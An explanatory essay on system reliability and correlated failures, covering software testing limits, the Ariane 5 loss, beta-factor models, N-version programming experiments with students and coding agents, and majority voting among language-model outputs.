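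Software doesn't wear out, but its faults follow the same pattern. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who repeatedly tested programs and removed the bugs they found. One program had these failure probabilities:

| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
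| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

A curve fitted to these figures predicts that each correction reduces the failure probability about fourfold. Each nine then takes between one and two corrections, however many nines the program already has. But a bug that affects one input in a million takes about a million random inputs to find, so each further nine takes about ten times as much testing as the one before. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work might hold for repairing faults, but not for finding them by random testing.

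Butler and Finelli extended the curve to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, with the program receiving ten inputs a second. The program would need 23 corrections, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The curve may overstate how much each correction helps, because the last three corrections in the table together reduced the failure probability by a factor of only 3.4. Inspecting a design or proving parts of it correct can reveal a bug before it causes a failure.

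### How many trials it takes to show a nine

Even if a component is reliable enough, showing this by testing takes many trials. Suppose it fails with probability ε on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below ε, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

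A component that really failed with probability ε or more would then pass the test at most one time in twenty.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (two nines) | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.001 (three nines) | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.0001 (four nines) | 29,956 | about 47,000 |
| 0.000000001 (nine nines) | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

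The trials must resemble actual use, and the component must stay the same throughout. If the tester finds and repairs a fault, the earlier trials don't count as tests of the repaired version. The same numbers apply to a language model's answers. For the Apollo computer, 17 flights of the final design without a permanent failure show only that its failure probability was below about 16% per flight, so evidence for the target of 0.2% had to come from other sources.

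Standardizing on one circuit made it easier to improve and made its reliability easier to measure. Showing a failure rate below 0.01 per million hours takes about 300 million part-hours without a failure. With 2,800 copies of the circuit in each machine, 42 computers collect that many in about 2,600 hours each. If each computer had only one copy, the same test would take about 800 years.

A complete flight-control system isn't available in thousands of copies for testing. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take, on average, to produce the first failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. It would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. One failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of software reliability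 anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

The limit depends on how quickly testers can run realistic trials. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day in service, but takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. They consider such systems outside the real-time software they studied. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. The two positions are compatible, because neither claims that testing can establish every level of reliability for every system.

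High reliability is hard to verify in redundant systems too. A designer can test one copy to 99.9% reliability and calculate that a majority vote of three copies exceeds 99.999%, but the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Testing the whole system directly would take as many trials as testing a single component with the same failure probability.

### What better components make unnecessary

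A computer made reliable by better components needs no voter, and NASA's Office of Logic Design notes that it is often easier to check because voting can't mask a broken part. Redundancy can also require so much weight, volume and power that using the same resources for a single computer may give a more reliable system.

Better components also help even when failures aren't independent. If a system needs all n of its parts and each fails with probability ε, the chance that at least one fails is at most nε. This holds however closely the failures are related, because adding the individual probabilities counts a joint failure more than once. In the 100-step task from the start, a component with ε = 0.0001 therefore keeps the failure probability at or below 1%. Voting among three copies gives no such guarantee, because the copies may fail together.

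## When parts fail together

The individual failure rates of two copies don't determine how often both fail at once. If each fails with probability ε, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from zero, if they never fail together, to ε, if they always do. For ε = 0.001, both would fail once in a million operations if their failures were independent, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to once in a thousand.

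The correlation coefficient ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for copies that always fail together. In terms of ρ,

P(both fail) = ε² + ρε(1 − ε)

When two parts each fail with probability ε = 0.1, a correlation of 0.05 between their failures makes joint failures only 1.45 times as common as independence predicts. At ε = 0.001, the same correlation makes them 51 times as common, because the rate predicted by independence, ε², is so small. A small correlation therefore increases joint failures by a larger factor when the components are more reliable.

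Copies can fail together because one cause disables them all, because a fault spreads from one part to another, or because some inputs are hard for every copy.

### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

A shared cause may be physical, such as a power cut or overheating, or a flaw in a design that all the copies use. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the main engine received its ignition command. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software.

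The software came from Ariane 4 with few changes. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory the number stayed well within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large to convert. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason within 72 milliseconds. The calculation had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

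The designers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The specification also required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, since a working backup can take over, but here the fault was in the design, and the rule switched off two healthy units. Lions blamed the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures.

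Once the first unit had failed, the second was certain to fail too, so adding more identical backups would not have helped. A better component would have prevented the loss. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, and Lions concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists the measures that followed, including a review of how the rocket manages double failures.

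### Faults that spread

The two inertial units failed from a shared flaw, but the rocket broke up because the fault spread. When the active unit stopped, it sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements. The computer calculated a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and came apart. Ariane 5 carried a second main computer, but given the same false data, it would probably have calculated the same correction.

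A failure can also spread by giving the remaining copies more work. If the two survivors of a repairable group of three are k times as likely to fail while they carry the extra load, the group's mean life is k times shorter. In the earlier example of three disks, if the survivors failed ten times as often while a lost disk was rebuilt, the calculated mean life would fall from 3,650 years to 365. The disks could be independent until the first one failed, so studying single failures would not reveal the problem.

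Keeping parts separate limits this kind of damage. Each copy can have its own power supply and enough spare capacity to carry the full load, and each part can check its inputs before using them. Rows of three voters also limit the damage.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from shared causes and that the rest are independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes it as the most basic model of its kind and notes its main assumption, that a shared cause disables every component in the group. For three channels with a two-out-of-three vote,

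P(failure) ≈ βε + 3[(1 − β)ε]²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that two channels fail separately. The table starts with channels that fail once in 1,000 operations.

| Design | Separate failures | Shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels, β = 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three channels, β = 5% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
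| Five channels, β = 5% | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three channels, β = 1% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three channels, β = 5%, ε = 0.0001 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If 5% of failures are shared, the system fails almost eighteen times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Adding two more channels reduces the failure probability by only about 5%, because no number of channels can bring it below βε. Redundancy can therefore add at most −log₁₀(β) nines, which is 1.3 nines for β = 5% and two for β = 1%.

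Better components lower the floor only if they reduce shared failures as well as random ones. If they do, making each channel ten times as reliable makes the whole system about ten times as reliable. That is less than the hundredfold gain the same improvement would bring if failures were independent, but far more than extra channels provide. If engineers remove only the random defects, for instance by burn-in, β rises and the floor stays where it was.

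Shared failures cause more system failures than separate ones do once β, the fraction of component failures that are shared, exceeds about 3ε, where ε is the probability that a component fails. With ε = 0.001, that threshold is 0.3%, and each additional nine of component reliability lowers it by a factor of ten.

The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Analysts first have to decide which components could fail from a shared cause. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says the components in such a group are usually similar in features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It also warns that uncertainty in the modeling can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures, which could distort decisions about safety. One way to overestimate them is to assume that a shared cause always disables every copy. More detailed models,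 such as the alpha-factor model, use separate fractions for events that disable two, three or more copies.

### A year of failures in Google's storage

Large storage systems have enough failures for researchers to measure how often copies are lost together. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010) studied a year of operation in tens of Google storage cells, each with 1,000 to 7,000 nodes. A node is a storage program running on one machine. The researchers counted a node as failed if it was unavailable for at least 15 minutes, and grouped failures into a burst when each began within two minutes of the one before.

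"Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems" reports that 37% of node failures belonged to a burst of at least two nodes. It estimates that chance alone would put only 8% of unrelated failures into a burst, so most of this clustering was not a coincidence. Some bursts hit many nodes in quick succession, as after a power outage. Others spread slowly at regular intervals, as when operators restarted machines one after another for an upgrade. Machines in the same rack often failed together. Of the bursts that hit ten or more nodes, only 3% had every node in a different rack.

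The researchers then modeled how long a piece of data would remain available with different numbers of copies. One available copy was enough, so the system didn't need the copies to vote. They compared the observed pattern of failures with a calculation in which nodes failed independently at the same overall rate. The table converts their results from days to years.

| Copies | Mean time to unavailability, observed bursts | Same, if independent | Overestimate |
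|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 years | 1,400 years | 3.4 times |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years | 200 times |
| 4 | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years | 20,000 times |
| 5 | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years | 3.7 million times |

These times are for one piece of data, and a single burst can affect millions of pieces, so even 19,000 years is not especially long. The figures come from a model, which the researchers checked against real cells. Its prediction was about three times the measured value in one cell and about a fifth of it in another. Errors of that size could explain the difference at two copies but not the much larger differences below it.

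If failures were independent, each extra copy would multiply the time by 2,000 or more. With the observed bursts, the factor is between 17 and 46, which is still one to two nines per copy. This is better than the fixed floor of the beta-factor model, because even the large bursts hit only 1% to 10% of the nodes in a cell and usually miss at least one copy. A designer who used the 37% figure as a beta factor would therefore greatly undervalue the extra copies.

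The location of copies matters as much as their number. Keeping all copies in different racks typically made data last three times as long in small and medium bursts of failures. Two copies in each of two data centers lasted about 77 times as long as four copies in one, if the second center could restore lost data within a day. This comparison assumes the data centers fail independently.

The benefit of better components depended on which failures they prevented. With three copies, a 10% cut in the disk failure rate increased availability by less than 1.5%, while a 10% cut in the node failure rate increased it by up to 18%. Faster repair helped much less than it would have if failures were independent. For data stored in six blocks with three check blocks, Ford and colleagues calculated that repairing 10% faster would reduce unavailability by 19% if failures were independent. With the real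 bursts of failures, repairing 90% faster reduced it by only 6%, because a large burst removes too many blocks at once for repair to begin. The researchers recommended shorter restarts because planned upgrades were a major source of joint failures.

### The effective number of votes

When copies vote, correlation reduces the information that each additional vote provides. Suppose there are N votes, each right with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each vote then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the sum includes N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

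p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

For independent votes, this would be p(1 − p)/N. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance as the correlated ones is therefore

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This is the effective number of votes. When ρ is positive, it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Votes | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
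| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.2, eleven votes already provide almost three quarters of the information that any number of votes could. The same limit matters for language models because agents often share training data and biases and so are not independent voters, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*.

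The effective number describes the spread of the votes, and it can make rare failures seem less likely than they are. In the beta-factor example, ρ is about 0.05, so the three channels are equivalent to 2.7 independent votes, but the system fails almost eighteen times as often as it would if the channels were independent. The failure rate of a highly reliable system depends on how often a majority of its channels fail together, which the average correlation alone doesn't determine.

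### Inputs that are hard for every copy

A program that fails on one input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). The randomness in when it fails comes from which inputs arrive. They add that design faults cause a growing share of hardware failures too, because engineers have become so good at limiting the effects of physical breakdown.

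Identical copies of a program share every bug. Separate teams can instead write different programs for the same task, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that these programs will generally not fail independently, even if the teams never influence each other.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that fail on x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If two programs come from this population at random, their failures on a given input are independent, and both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

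P(both fail) = E[θ²] = ε² + Var(θ)

where ε is the average of θ, the failure probability of a single program. A variance can't be negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match the prediction only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. The reason for the dependence is that one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed as well.

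Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, so that half of all programs fail on them, and one program in 10,000 fails on each of the others. The average failure probability is

ε = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability ε², or 0.000026. The true probability is 0.0025, about 96 times as high, which comes from 0.01 × 0.5² plus a negligible amount for the easy inputs. When one program fails, the other also fails 49% of the time. The correlation is also about 0.49, so any number of such programs is worth no more than about two independent votes.

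A vote among three programs fails on half of the hard inputs, so its failure probability is 0.005, almost the same as for a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would be 0.00008. Adding more programs doesn't help, because a majority would still be wrong on half of the hard inputs.

With many programs, a majority vote succeeds on nearly every input with θ below one half and fails on nearly every input with θ above it. Condorcet's condition therefore has to hold for each input, not just on average. Suppose 60% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. An average program is then right 99.4% of the time, but a vote of three fails on 0.65% of inputs, compared with 0.6% for one program, and with many programs the figure approaches 1%. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a case in which seven programs were best and adding more made the system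 less reliable.

Their milder example may be closer to what a careful project could achieve. On about 99% of inputs, no program in the population fails. No input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure probability is 0.0002. Using five programs reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 100, whereas the factor would be more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Redundancy still works here, but getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the five needed under independence.

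Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so these distributions are illustrations. Only later experiments with separately written programs could show how large the effect is in practice. Eckhardt and Lee also counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed and a voter could have detected the problem. Their formula gives an average over all the pairs that might be chosen, so two particular programs might never fail on the same input.

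### Deliberately different methods

The variance term comes from drawing all the programs from one population, so that the same inputs are hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If method A gives inputs the difficulties θ_A and method B gives them θ_B, then

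P(both fail) = ε_A ε_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap. Each program fails as often as before, but on an input that is hard for one, the other fails only once in 10,000 times. The probability that both fail together is now about 0.000001, 26 times lower than if their failures were independent and about 2,500 times lower than for two programs written by the same method.

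This gain disappears quickly if the hard inputs overlap. If 1% of one method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, which is what chance alone would produce, the programs fail together as often as independent programs would. If half are hard for both, joint failures are 48 times as common as independence predicts. To do better than independence, a designer would need methods with almost entirely different weaknesses, not just programs that look different.

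Littlewood and Miller described a method as a series of decisions and showed that different decisions are likely to lead to different behavior. For some systems that work as long as one version works, they found the best way to divide the methods among the versions. Nuclear plants' protection systems are similar in that they commonly have parallel channels of different design, each of which can trigger a safe shutdown on its own, according to Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*. For two-out-of-three voting, however, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that didn't depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

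Improving the individual programs can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If every version has to pass the same tests, for example, the remaining faults will tend to affect the inputs that those tests missed. Two programs will usually still fail together less often than before testing, but the reduction will be smaller than the improvement in each program would suggest.

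## Do separately written programs fail independently?

In the 1970s, the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system runs them all and votes on their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that such programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, but not how much more often. Researchers have since measured this, first with programs by students and, in 2026, with programs by AI models.

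### The argument for N-version programming

The argument has four steps:

- A program fails because of faults in its design, and every copy has the same faults.
- Teams that work separately make different mistakes.
- Programs with different mistakes rarely fail on the same input.
- If only one of three programs fails on an input, the other two agree and outvote it.

The last step requires correct programs to produce matching outputs, which can be hard to ensure when they round numbers differently. Most of the dispute, however, is about the two middle steps.

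*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes engineers' hopes that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that the savings on testing would help pay for the extra versions. One proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. Some critical systems already used pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. On the Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. Two programs are enough when there is a safe response to disagreement, but they give no protection if both are wrong in the same way.

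### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Earlier experimenters had either assumed independence or used designs that couldn't test it. Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, in Pascal, and were told not to discuss the task. The researchers had rewritten the specification after another group found ambiguities in it, to reduce the risk that students would misunderstand it in the same way.

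Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. A program then had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. This screening was fairly lenient, since a program that fails once in 1,000 inputs would pass it 82% of the time. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

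Individually, the programs were reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. The average failure probability was 0.07%.

If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that none fails, and P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) is the chance that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, this gives about 127 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. If failures were independent, the count would vary around 127 with a standard deviation of about 11, so the observed count was about 100 standard deviations too high. A deviation of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence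 level. Larger coincidences stood out even more. At least three versions failed together on 704 inputs, where independence predicts fewer than one, and on two inputs eight versions failed.

Having the same teachers doesn't explain the shared failures, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, there would have been only about a 26% chance of even one shared failure.

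### Why the same inputs defeated different programs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half were shared by two or more programs. Many of the unshared faults were slips, such as one programmer's use of the wrong index for a coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults tended to come from subtler misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, but checked for only one of the two possible values, 0 and 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

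Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that apparently different errors could also cause failures on the same inputs, because some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For example, three points that lie almost on a line might upset the calculation of an angle in one program and of a circle in another. They concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably do little to prevent these shared failures.

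*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps of the inputs on which some of the programs failed. The failures filled solid regions of very different sizes. One region was visible on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, while another was visible only at a spacing of one millionth. A test input that falls just outside such a region does not reveal the fault, which helps explain how these faults survived testing.

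The maps also suggested a way to make copies of a single program fail separately, by giving each copy slightly different data. In a trial, the researchers moved each radar point by 0.01 on a scale from −40 to 40 and ran the program again. This worked well against one fault and poorly against another. The method can be used only where small changes to the input leave the correct answer unchanged.

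### Objections to the experiment

Avižienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. This account of the dispute relies mainly on that reply, so it mostly reflects Knight and Leveson's side.

The critics argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs beforehand and that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment. They added that the students' programs failed less often than those in the critics' own studies that reported failure rates. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group that analyzed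 that experiment, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

The critics also cited their own study at UCLA, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Later testing of the UCLA programs found five more faults, including another identical pair. The numbers are small, but they suggest that shared faults are more likely than others to survive testing.

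Another objection was that the anti-missile problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. Both sets of programs were small by industrial standards, so neither study shows how often large programs fail together. Knight and Leveson had warned in 1986 that their result might not extend to other applications.

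The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. The critics pointed out that a vote gives a wrong result only if the faulty programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no result is also a failure. The critics' definition suits a railway that can stop its trains when the programs disagree, but not a system that has to keep working.

### Voting without independence

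Voting helped considerably even though the programs did not fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. Based on the counts of joint failures, a vote among three programs failed on 37 on average, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. Voting therefore added about 1.3 nines instead of 2.8. In the NASA experiment, it reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, or by about 1.5 nines. In a UCLA experiment with much weaker programs, the rate fell only from 0.27 to 0.20, though Knight and Leveson thought the experiment's 100 inputs might have been chosen for their difficulty.

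These gains don't show that extra versions are the best use of money. Of the university experiments that Knight and Leveson discussed, only Shimeall and Leveson's had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more testing. That experiment used eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures, so testing and voting may miss the same faults.

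Knight and Leveson objected most strongly to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability. US aviation rules allowed a critical system about one failure in a billion hours, and nobody had shown that the method could guarantee a rate that low.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Hiring several teams multiplies the cost of development, but a coding agent (a language model with tools for writing and running programs) can produce another version much more cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models, and Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight of the attempts passed the 200 entrance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

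| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but votes among them failed more often. Joint failures were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. This ratio understates the problem, because one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. Among programs written in the same language, each language had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal if failures were independent.

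The number 419 recurs because many programs failed on the same inputs. The published totals match almost perfectly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on those 419 inputs and two others shared another ten failures. On that reading, an average program had 157 shared failures and 230 others. Voting among three programs removed almost all of the others, but reduced the shared failures only to 131, because almost a third of all trios contained at least two of the 18 programs.

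The most common mistake was in conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but a circle with a radius of 1 is large enough. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared faults to weaknesses in the specification. The circle conditions seem difficult more than ambiguous, though Ron and colleagues found an ambiguity in two other conditions, where two ways of measuring an angle give different answers at limited precision.

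Changing the language or the agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55% of those from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same system. The figures were 55% for pairs in different languages and 63% for pairs in the same language.

Choosing a better component would have worked well here. None of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so each did better than the average vote. A vote among all 48 programs would also have been right every time, because 27 of them never failed. The easiest use of the extra programs might have been to find the mistake. Comparing a correct program with one of the 18 would have revealed a disagreement after about 2,400 random inputs on average, and someone could then have corrected the mistake.

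The experiment covers one small problem, and Ron and colleagues ran each combination only once, so another run could give different counts. The voting result also depended mostly on a single common mistake, without which the votes would have been almost perfect.

### Does a different model, language or prompt help?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested many more problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers used three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination gave 900 attempts per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests. Each problem's test suite had ten ordinary tests and about twenty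 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and their failures are independent, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. The overlap score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual number exceeds this average. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests should share 1.6 failures on average. If they share all four, the score is 3, the highest possible with ten tests.

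The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than independence predicts. The average rose to 3.39 on edge cases, partly because that group had more tests, which allows higher scores. The baseline also treats all tests in a group as equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects hard tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Shared failures on hard tests reduce the benefit of voting just as much as other shared failures do.

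In simulated votes, the average program solved 88% of problems completely, a vote of three solved 90%, and a vote of five solved 91%. Voting among five programs reduced failures from 12% to 9%, which adds about a tenth of a nine. The researchers also calculated the gain voting would have produced if failures were independent, and the table shows what share of it votes of three achieved.

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
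|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and the choice of models mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap of any pair, with a score of 0.80. Voting among three of their programs achieved 59% of the possible gain, and voting among five achieved 69%. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs was less reliable than using a single program. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

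Programs that fail on different tests may still have the same fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most failed for the same reason. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, and the programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. A designer who chose versions because their test results differed could therefore still get several with the same fault.

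No combination of models did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS solved 98% of the problems by itself, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS voting with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. The researchers left out the largest models available and excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so these percentages may not apply to newer systems or other tasks. They advise designers to test the strongest single model before paying for several versions.

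## Voting among language model outputs

The votes in the previous section were whole programs written by coding agents. An agent can also use voting to choose a single answer or action while it works, with votes coming from repeated samples of one model or from different models. Repeated samples can differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much these choices vary.

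### Repeated samples from one model

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the standard method, self-consistency, in 2022. A model reasons through the same question several times, and the most common final answer is used. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to end at the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-consistency raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

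For a given question, prompt and temperature, a language model has a fixed probability of producing each possible answer, so with enough samples the vote picks the model's most common answer. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, adding samples removes random errors on questions where that answer is correct and makes an error almost certain on questions where it is wrong. The vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the language model's most common answer is correct.

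Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of five samples is right 63% of the time, but a vote of 31 is right only 56% of the time, and a very large vote 50%. The first few votes mostly correct errors on the easier questions. After that, adding votes lowers accuracy, mainly because wrong answers more often outvote right ones on the harder questions.

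*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models of up to 20 billion parameters. The table shows averages across the models.

| Questions | One sample right | At least one of 30 right | Gain from voting, 2 to 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 34.3% | 54.4% | 0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (math) | 18.0% | 28.9% | 1.0 points |
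| MATH-500 (math) | 29.7% | 47.1% | 1.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | 0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | 0.8 points |

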